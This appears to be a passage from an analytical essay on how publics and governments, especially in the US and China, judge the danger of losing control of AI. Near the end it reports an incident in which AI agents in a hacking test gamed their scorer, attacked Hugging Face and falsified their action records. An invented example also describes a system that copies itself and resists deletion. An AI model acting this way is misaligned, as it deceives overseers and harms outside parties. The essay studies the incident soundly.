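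The researchers largely avoided this problem by also making people choose between two proposals, since even someone who rates everything highly must pick one. Inattention was still a problem, as 53% of Indian and 44% of American participants failed a test that told them exactly which two boxes to tick. The main results were much the same without those participants, but other online surveys may be less robust.

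People in China may also hide their opinions. When the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked Chinese people directly whether they supported the Communist Party, more than 90% said yes. The researchers then used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. One group sees several harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Measured this way, support for the party was between 50% and 70%.

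In China, fear of AI is probably a less sensitive subject than opposition to the Communist Party, and officials have talked about AI's risks. But the government treats AI as a national priority, so some people may hesitate to call it dangerous in a survey. A list experiment about losing control of AI could show how many people hesitate.

Some survey questions measure how much people expect AI to change their lives, and someone who expects it to destroy their livelihood would give the same answer as someone who is hopeful about it. For example, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI, and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

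### Whether countries differ as much about catastrophe

The main questions in the Pew, Ipsos and Melbourne surveys are not about extinction or loss of control, and no large survey appears to have covered either topic with representative samples in both China and the West. Separate national polls are the next best evidence.

Germans were far less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned about AI in general (29% compared with 50%), but apparently at least as likely to fear losing control of it. In June 2023, interviewers working for the German federal government asked 1,506 people by telephone whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. About 40% strongly agreed and another 30% somewhat agreed (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*). In the United States, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October 2026 that they worried about AI getting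 out of control and endangering humanity's future.

The two polls on control were more than three years apart, and the American question described a worse outcome. The German poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement. The polls therefore can't show which country was more afraid, but they do show that fear of losing control can be widespread in a country that scores low on Pew's question.

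The Melbourne survey also found that countries differed more in their hopes than in their fears. Trust in AI was 18 points higher in emerging economies, but people across the 47 countries had similar concerns about its risks, and 79% overall were concerned. At least 29% of people must have been both optimistic and worried, since 68% were optimistic and 61% were worried. But the researchers asked about risks such as cyberattacks, lost jobs and misinformation, which people can fear without expecting a catastrophe.

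Some of the German results suggest that people in more hopeful countries would be less afraid of losing control of AI. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 84% of Germans who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 47% of those who strongly agreed. If people elsewhere were similar, the fear would be much less common in a country where everyone strongly agreed than it is in Germany, but almost half the people there would still have it.

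Countries probably differ less in their fear of an AI catastrophe than in their views of AI in general, though they are unlikely to be equally afraid. The evidence for this comes mostly from Western countries and from questions about lesser harms. A survey that put YouGov's question about AI ending humanity to people in China, India and the United States at the same time would be a much better test.

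### What people and experts in China think

Chinese optimism about AI also appears in a survey that did not use an online panel. For the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll in 2019, Gallup asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next twenty years. In China, 59% said it would mostly help and 9% said mostly harm. This was three years before ChatGPT, when few people anywhere had used a capable AI system.

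Chinese people are optimistic about AI but still support regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.59 out of 7, compared with 5.40 in the United States. This was the highest unadjusted average of the seven countries. But they seemed less willing than Westerners to give up innovation for regulation. Across all seven countries, a proposal meant to strengthen safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to win than one meant to strengthen innovation. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but their preference was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

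Chinese participants also preferred national to international regulation, especially for AI in warfare, while Americans had no clear preference. In the Melbourne survey, however, a clear majority in every country, including China, supported international laws on AI. Participants in that survey could endorse several kinds of regulation, whereas those in the other survey had to choose. Many Chinese people may therefore accept international rules, such as a treaty, but prefer their own government's.

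Some of China's best-known computer scientists fear losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

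Such statements show that the fear is not only Western, but the people who sign them may be unusual among Chinese researchers. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers around the world, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. That gave researchers from Asia more reason to think about the danger early, though it doesn't show that they did. Finding out how common Yao's view is would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of Chinese AI researchers.

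### Whether left and right divide other countries

In Germany in 2023, people's voting intentions helped explain their support for AI rules but not their fear of losing control of AI. Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, which models how survey answers depend on one another, to estimate how much of the variation in each answer the others explained. Whether people intended to vote for the left, the right or neither explained 13.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI and 0.0% of the variation in fear that AI would become uncontrollable.

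Even the division over rules was modest, with 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters favouring legal requirements. The zero for fear may be slightly too low, because the model leaves out links too weak to appear consistently in the data. The researchers also grouped all right-wing parties together, which could hide a difference between mainstream conservatives and the far right. But a division as large as the American one in 2026, when liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, would probably have appeared.

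The seven-country survey seems to support the same conclusion. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. People on the left scored 0.09 points higher than those in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Age, education and income mattered about as much as perceived risk. For example, people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35.

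This is weaker evidence about fear than it may appear. The researchers measured the effect of ideology on support for regulation among people who saw the same amount of risk. If left-wing people supported regulation because they were more afraid of AI, the researchers would have counted that as an effect of perceived risk instead of ideology. The study therefore shows that ideology adds little to support for regulation once people agree about the risk, but not whether it affects how much risk they see. The researchers also measured ideology by views on inequality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so a nationalist who favours generous welfare would count as left-wing.

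Political outlook affects which governments people trust. Poushter and colleagues found that people on the right were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. So were European supporters of right-wing populist parties, who were also less likely than other Europeans to trust the European Union on AI. These supporters might therefore take a warning from Washington more seriously than the same warning from Brussels, even if they feared AI as much as anyone else.

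On present evidence, the left and right may be divided over AI danger mainly in the United States, where they are also most sharply divided over climate change. But the German interviews took place in 2023, before most politicians had said anything about losing control of AI. Americans still showed no division by party over AI in general in the summer of 2025, so the agreement among Germans may not have lasted.

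### National averages and national identity

Two countries can differ in their average fear of AI without that fear being part of either country's identity. South Koreans may worry less than Americans because they expect AI to help their economy, or because they hear different news. Their view would be part of their national identity only if a South Korean who feared AI would seem disloyal or foreign.

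Opinion about AI varies far more within countries than between them. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. If all 25 countries in Pew's survey count equally, nationality accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether a person is mainly concerned.

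American opinion has also changed too quickly to be a settled part of national identity. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share who were mainly concerned at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. In 2021 Americans were only slightly more worried than people in the median country were in 2025. They became much more worried in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and other countries could change as quickly after a shock of their own.

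National loyalty is easier to see in opinions about who should lead and regulate AI. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in developing AI. In its 25-country survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Trust in the two leading AI powers was lower, with 37% of people in the median country trusting the United States and 27% trusting China.

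These opinions could hinder agreement about the danger even if people everywhere feared AI equally. The first warning that a system was escaping control would probably come from an American or Chinese company or government, and most people abroad would have little confidence in it. People's trust in a country to regulate AI also closely followed their general opinion of that country, so a trade war or military crisis could make its warnings less credible even if nothing about the AI system had changed.

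Researchers could adapt the Zika experiment to test whether fear of AI is becoming tied to nationality. They would give people in China and the United States the same facts about losing control of AI, and tell each person that the warning came from scientists at home, in the rival country, or in both. If the foreign warning made people less worried than they were before reading it, especially those most attached to their country, that would suggest that doubting the danger had become a form of patriotism.

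## How rivalry between the United States and China affects agreement on the danger

Two countries can believe the same warning about AI and both refuse to slow down, because each expects the other to keep going. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Such rivalry framing, which presents AI mainly as a contest between countries that one of them must win, gives people a reason to keep building a technology they fear.

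### Different reasons for not slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown may disagree with one another about whether AI is dangerous. The table separates three of their reasons.

| Reason for not slowing down | Do they accept that AI could endanger everyone? | What might change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is not real | No | Evidence that AI can escape human control |
| The danger is real, but a rival's lead would be worse | Yes | Confidence that the rival will slow down too |
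| The danger comes from the rival's AI, not from AI as such | No | Evidence that their own country's AI can escape control too |

Some people believe AI endangers everyone but fear a rival's lead even more. They agree about the danger and disagree only about priorities. People who fear only the rival's AI may sound just as alarmed, but a warning about a Chinese system would probably make them want American companies to go faster.

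Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the view that only Chinese AI is dangerous in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. That argument makes sense for cyberattacks, where the harm depends on who uses the AI, but much less sense for loss of control, since an American system that nobody could switch off would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one would. Bessent has also spoken of risks that both countries share, so he probably does not think the danger is only Chinese.

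Politicians' reasons for opposing a slowdown can be hard to tell apart. In September, Trump both dismissed the warnings and argued that America had to stay ahead of China. One way to find out what a politician believes is to ask whether they would support a slowdown if inspectors could confirm that China was slowing down too. A politician who only feared a Chinese lead should say yes, but one who thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to.

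### What Americans would risk for safety

Many Americans seem to believe that AI is dangerous but still don't want their country to fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead over other countries.

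If respondents split evenly on a slowdown that might lose the lead, at least 13% of them must have rejected it while thinking that AI could destroy humanity (63 + 50 − 100). If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 32%. The two views can be consistent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could call it a real possibility but think that Chinese dominance is much more likely and nearly as bad.

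The headline of Goddard's article attributes the division over regulation to fear of China, but the poll results he quotes do not establish that. Trump's voters may care more about the lead because they worry less about AI, rather than because they worry more about China.

Caution was much more popular in an earlier poll by Fox News. In late 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most of them still chose caution. Fox News did not say that the careful approach might mean falling behind, whereas Politico asked about that possibility. Some voters may therefore support caution only as long as they don't think it means falling behind.

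Some people may want their country to be cautious about AI and also to lead in it. In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that Americans on average weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should work with China to avoid a dangerous race.

None of these polls shows whether presenting AI as a rivalry with China changes what people think. Researchers could test this with another version of the Zika experiment, in which only some participants read that China was close behind and all were asked separately whether AI is dangerous and whether they support safety rules. If reading about China reduced only support for the rules, people would still agree on the danger and would need only reassurance about China. A drop in belief as well would mean that the message about rivalry also weakens agreement that AI is dangerous.

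Presenting AI as a contest with China might bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, as nonpartisan reports about China did in Myrick's experiment, but they would be united against China rather than in the view that AI is dangerous.

### Why agreement on the danger is not enough

Two governments that both accept the danger can still end up racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. The table gives one government's payoff for each outcome, with higher numbers being better. The rival has the same payoffs.

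| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Government races | 8 | 4 |

If the rivalry is modeled as a game, both governments do best when both slow down. A government that races ahead while its rival slows down does less well, because it might lose control of its own system. A government that slows down alone gets nothing, since it falls behind and is still in danger from the rival's AI.

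Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Slowing down is better only if 10p > 4 + 4p, which means that p must be greater than two thirds. If each government sees a 60% chance that the other will slow down, racing is worth 6.4 and slowing down is worth 6. Both therefore race, and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had slowed down.

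Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare, even if everyone would rather have the stag.

Even if each government knows that the other accepts the danger, it can't be sure that the other will stop, because fear of the danger may lead a rival to race. A common judgment may therefore be necessary for stopping a dangerous system, as premise 1 holds, but not sufficient. How much confidence each government needs depends on the payoffs, as the next table shows.

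| Change to the example | Chance of the rival slowing above which slowing down is better |
|---|---|
| No change | 67% |
| If both race, the outcome is worth 1 instead of 4, because they are more likely to lose control | 33% |
| Slowing down alone is worth 3 instead of 0, because the government would soon notice and catch up | 33% |
| Racing while the rival slows is worth 12 instead of 8 | Racing is always better |

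Stronger evidence of danger helps, since governments that expect a race to end badly need less confidence in each other to slow down. Inspections can help just as much, because they limit the harm a government suffers if its rival cheats. But neither would be enough if a government valued winning above mutual restraint, as in the last row. It would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so other countries would have to threaten it with penalties or offer it something in return for slowing down.

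Real governments have more options than these two. They can slow down a little, see how the rival responds, and then slow down further, which makes trusting the rival less risky. But they also have to consider other countries and companies that might overtake both sides.

In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5% of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on relations between the United States and China.

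### What governments have recognised together

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The risks they recognised included problems controlling such AI.

The United States and China have rarely agreed on as much since. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain complained that the text did too little to address national security, so refusing to sign did not always mean denying that AI is dangerous. Both the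 United States and China endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, but it was voluntary and mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific assessment. A panel nominated by 29 countries, including China, and three international organisations advised on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States had backed the first edition. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to put its name to the final version, according to Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project.

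Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models increasingly detected when they were being tested, which could hide dangerous capabilities.

A country's presence on the list does not mean that its government accepts this assessment, because the countries' nominees gave only technical feedback and the independent writers decided what to publish. China's participation therefore shows a willingness to discuss loss of control more than a belief that it could happen. The American absence may also matter less than it seems, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other American companies reviewed drafts. No company from mainland China is listed as a reviewer.

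In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

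Her argument was about sovereignty and competition, and did not require her to deny that AI was dangerous. China's vote was not evidence that it was afraid, because a government can support an international panel to gain influence or a share of the technology. China's representative asked the panel to treat "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a core issue.

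Support for a UN resolution on AI may depend on which country proposes it. In November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and a related series of talks, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The European Union had welcomed the same panel in February, so it was probably objecting to Russia's sponsorship or to something else in the text.

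Scientists from rival countries have found it easier to agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research that its contributors broadly agree is needed to make AI safe. Its steering committee included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China as well as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. These researchers chose to attend a conference on AI safety, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues. They could still help in a crisis, because each government would have scientists who already knew and trusted their counterparts abroad.

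### What Trump and Xi agreed

The most important talks have been between the two governments. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

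The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both as planning to "exchange views on risks and benefits", without naming any of those risks. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for all AI. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's version still used "AI".

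On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and to work together on reducing risks while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that there was no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

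Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remained under human control. This is the closest either leader came to describing the danger as shared. But Xinhua is a state news agency and attributes the remark only to Xi. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told leaders at a regional summit in the city that he opposed global rules on AI.

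BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI. Bessent said one result was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This extended a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, an understanding that had survived a change of president.

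Keeping people involved in military decisions reduces the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't protect against an AI system that ignores its owners. Such a system could act without orders, or give a commander false information that the commander then acts on.

The United States was also trying to hold China back in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne. Slower Chinese progress might make Americans feel safer about slowing their own. But the restrictions also give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that any American proposal for a joint slowdown is another way to keep China behind.

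The warning channel may be the most useful result of these meetings, even though it is vague. Either government could use it to tell the other privately, within hours, that it had recognised the danger. The two governments could set up the channel without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which is some evidence against premise 4. But they would find it much harder to agree to shut down a system because of one message, especially if it came from the rival that would benefit from the shutdown.

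### Whether arms control is a good precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union limited a shared danger while remaining enemies. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and allowed each other's inspectors to check. By the end of 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI, but not on anything comparable to a test ban.

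The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised the danger of nuclear weapons, but their 1963 test ban covered only tests they could check without trusting each other. Each side could detect most of the forbidden explosions from a distance, partly by their radioactive fallout. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets would accept no more than three, and the treaty left underground tests out.

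The treaty also shows that a country can accept limits while it is ahead. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the treaty did not require it to give any up. American leaders might likewise accept an AI agreement that preserved their lead, though Chinese leaders would then have more reason to refuse.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or running an online shop, and people can copy a finished model to another country in hours. The ban on biological weapons may be a closer comparison. The Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviets secretly built an enormous weapons programme. Limits on AI would be easier to enforce if inspectors could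 count the specialised chips needed to train the most advanced models and monitor how companies used them.

The parties to an AI agreement would also have more to lose than the parties to nuclear arms agreements did. Governments owned the warheads and earned no money from them, whereas AI companies expect large profits and can lobby against an agreement at home.

Soviet and American leaders knew that nuclear weapons could destroy a city because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. They could agree about the danger while blaming each other for it. To agree that people could lose control of AI, the American and Chinese governments would each have to admit that their own AI might be the threat, without a disaster to prove it. But a government that believed this would have a reason to restrain its own systems whatever its rival did, while governments had much less reason to limit their nuclear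 weapons unilaterally.

Although Hiroshima had shown how dangerous nuclear weapons were, it took the United States and the Soviet Union 18 years and a crisis that nearly ended in war to agree to limit nuclear testing. If AI companies can build a dangerous system within a few years, an agreement on AI that takes 18 years will come too late.

Disputes over other issues can also prevent an agreement that both sides want. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never came into force. A dispute over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, could similarly prevent an agreement between the United States and China. According to Xinhua, after Xi called for cooperation on AI in Shenzhen, he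 warned Trump to avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan.

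## Whether a divided public can still reach a common judgment

Soviet leaders did not need to trust an American warning to know what a nuclear bomb could do to a city. If an AI system gave equally plain evidence of danger, parties and countries that distrust each other might still agree about the danger, which would make premise 3 false. Premise 4 could fail separately, because people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still want the same thing done.

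### What evidence can do when trust is divided

Whether a divided public can agree depends heavily on whether both sides accept the evidence. In an invented example, two groups of voters each think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system will escape human control. The company that built it then warns that it is dangerous. One group trusts the company and thinks it would be four times as likely to give this warning if the danger were real, so this group should raise its estimate to 50%. The other group suspects the company of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors and thinks it would give the warning either way, so this group should stay at 20%.

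Later the system copies itself onto outside computers and blocks its owners' attempts to delete the copies. Both groups accept that this happened, and both think it is ten times as likely to happen if the danger is real as if it is not.

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. To update a belief, a person multiplies the first number by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. For the trusting group, the warning changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, or 50%. The distrustful group stays at 1 to 4. The escape then multiplies the first number by 10 in both groups, which gives odds of 40 to 4 in the trusting group and 10 to 4 in the distrustful one.

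| | Trusting group | Distrustful group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| After the company's warning | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| After the escape, which both accept | 91% | 71% | 20 points |

The warning divided the groups even though nobody reasoned badly or tried to fit in with friends. The escape narrowed the gap by only about a third but, more usefully, it convinced the distrustful group that the danger was probably real. If both groups had trusted the source of the warning, both would have reached 50% confidence in the danger before anything went wrong, when there was more time to act.

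The escape would do much less to produce agreement if people disagreed about what it meant. If the distrustful group suspected that human hackers were behind it, they might think it only twice as likely if the danger were real as if it were not, and their estimate of the probability that the danger is real would rise to just 33%. They might also have taken the company's warning as a sign of a scam. If the warning had halved their odds, their estimate would have fallen to 11%, and even an escape they fully accepted would have raised it only to 56%.

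Two groups can also act together without agreeing on the probability. Shutting a system down is worthwhile if the harm from the shutdown is less than the harm from losing control multiplied by the chance of losing control. If losing control would be ten times as bad as a shutdown, anyone who puts the chance above 10% should support one, and both groups would have done so from the start. But people who think a shutdown would let China dominate the world may consider it 80% as bad as losing control. They would need to be more than 80% sure of the danger, so if the distrustful group held this view, it would still refuse at 71%. Divided sides may therefore find it harder to agree on how harmful a shutdown would be than on how likely the danger is.

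When everyone sees the evidence, rather than officials sharing it in private, each side also knows that the other has seen it, which a common judgment requires.

### Whether a shared threat unites people

Americans united after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks, and three days after the attacks Congress authorised the use of force with only one vote against. Myrick points out that this unity faded quickly. Within two years, the parties were further apart than ever before in their ratings of the president and in how their members of Congress talked about foreign adversaries.

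To find out how typical this was, Myrick matched 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 with a list of international crises. The partisan gap in presidential approval narrowed by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and could no longer be distinguished from chance. It may have lasted somewhat longer for crises that led to violence. Election years widened the gap by more than crises narrowed it.

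Presidential approval is an imperfect measure of unity, since people can dislike a president and still agree with him about a threat. Myrick therefore also studied speeches in Congress, using software to guess a speaker's party from their words about a foreign country. The harder the party was to guess, the more alike the two parties sounded. Earlier in the twentieth century, the parties sounded more alike when discussing a country that was in a crisis with the United States. That pattern has since disappeared, though the evidence for it came mostly from a handful of crises before 1940.

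Myrick's 2019 survey experiment on China provides a more direct test. A report from nonpartisan experts cut the difference between the parties in how threatening they found China to about a third, while the same report under Donald Trump's name doubled it. But the experts' report did not bring the parties closer on whether military force against China was acceptable. This gives premise 4 some support, since people who agree about a threat may still disagree about the response.

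Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and added a version with a warning from Joe Biden. By then leaders of both parties saw China as a threat. Warnings from Biden and from Trump mostly moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, toward tougher policies. A partisan messenger seems to do less damage once both parties have accepted the danger, so the risk is greatest before they do.

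A two-week rally could allow a single decision, such as ordering a company to shut down a dangerous system, but it would not keep companies from building another one over the next ten years. A rally can also form behind the wrong explanation, because Americans tend to support the president in a crisis. If a president wrongly blamed an AI disaster on Chinese hackers, the country might unite against China while the system that caused the disaster kept running.

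### The attack on Hugging Face

Americans got a real incident to react to on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

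The attack grew out of a test of hacking ability, in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same system, and on 8 July one of them started using it to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

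Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. On 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including some that acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Agents also found a way to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

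People can accept these findings and still disagree about what they mean. Someone who fears losing control of AI can point out that hundreds of agents organised themselves, attacked an outside company and tampered with the evidence. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, that they were trying to pass a test rather than gain power, and that the attack wound down within about a day as many agents' runs ended. In the two-group example, the worried person might consider the attack ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the sceptic only twice as likely.

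A distrustful person could also question the investigation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and could remove confidential information from their report. They had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. But they stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI had little reason to invent an attack that embarrassed it, so these limits cast more doubt on some details than on the main findings.

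### What the polls can show about its effect

The attack had no visible effect on the share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked about this seven weeks before the disclosure, and YouGov (2026) reported answers to the same question four days after it. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share. The last row of the table comes from the AP-NORC poll, which asked whether AI was developing "too fast".

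| Dates in 2026 | Source | Too quickly or too fast |
|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% |
| 29 May–1 June | The Economist/YouGov | 65% |
| 25–27 July, after the disclosure | YouGov | 63% |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% |

The two YouGov polls are the best comparison. The change between them has a margin of error of about 5 points, so they rule out a large increase but not a small one. The share of people who did not trust AI to make ethical decisions also hardly changed, from 75% to 73%.

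These questions could easily have missed a change in people's beliefs about the danger. A person who already thought AI was advancing too quickly had no way to express greater alarm. Someone whose estimate of the danger rose from 20% to 33% might answer every question the same way as before. Many people had probably not heard of the attack, and METR did not publish its findings until 26 August.

It is also hard to tell whether the attack divided the parties. The partisan gap on the pace of AI was 12 points in YouGov's July poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll. That 10-point difference is about equal to the margin of error for comparing the two gaps, and the pollsters used different methods. YouGov found concern about AI rising quickly by late September, but by then Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown and Trump had dismissed the warnings, so nobody can say how much of the rise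 came from the attack.

A question about the danger itself would be more informative. In the poll before the disclosure, 22% of Americans agreed that if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth would die, while 50% disagreed and 28% were unsure. Pollsters could ask the same people that question again after an incident, along with whether they had heard of the incident, to see who had changed their mind.

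The attack is still some evidence for premise 3. A large group of AI agents broke into a company, the developer admitted it, and the most comparable polls barely changed. It would probably take a worse event to persuade both sides, and that might come too late. One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If more capable agents become better at falsifying records, which seems plausible, later warnings could be both rarer and harder to notice.

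### Whose agreement is needed

Voters cannot switch off an AI system, so a common judgment in an emergency may depend on a few hundred people in governments and companies. Myrick notes that presidents have particular freedom to act on security because of their constitutional powers and access to secret information.

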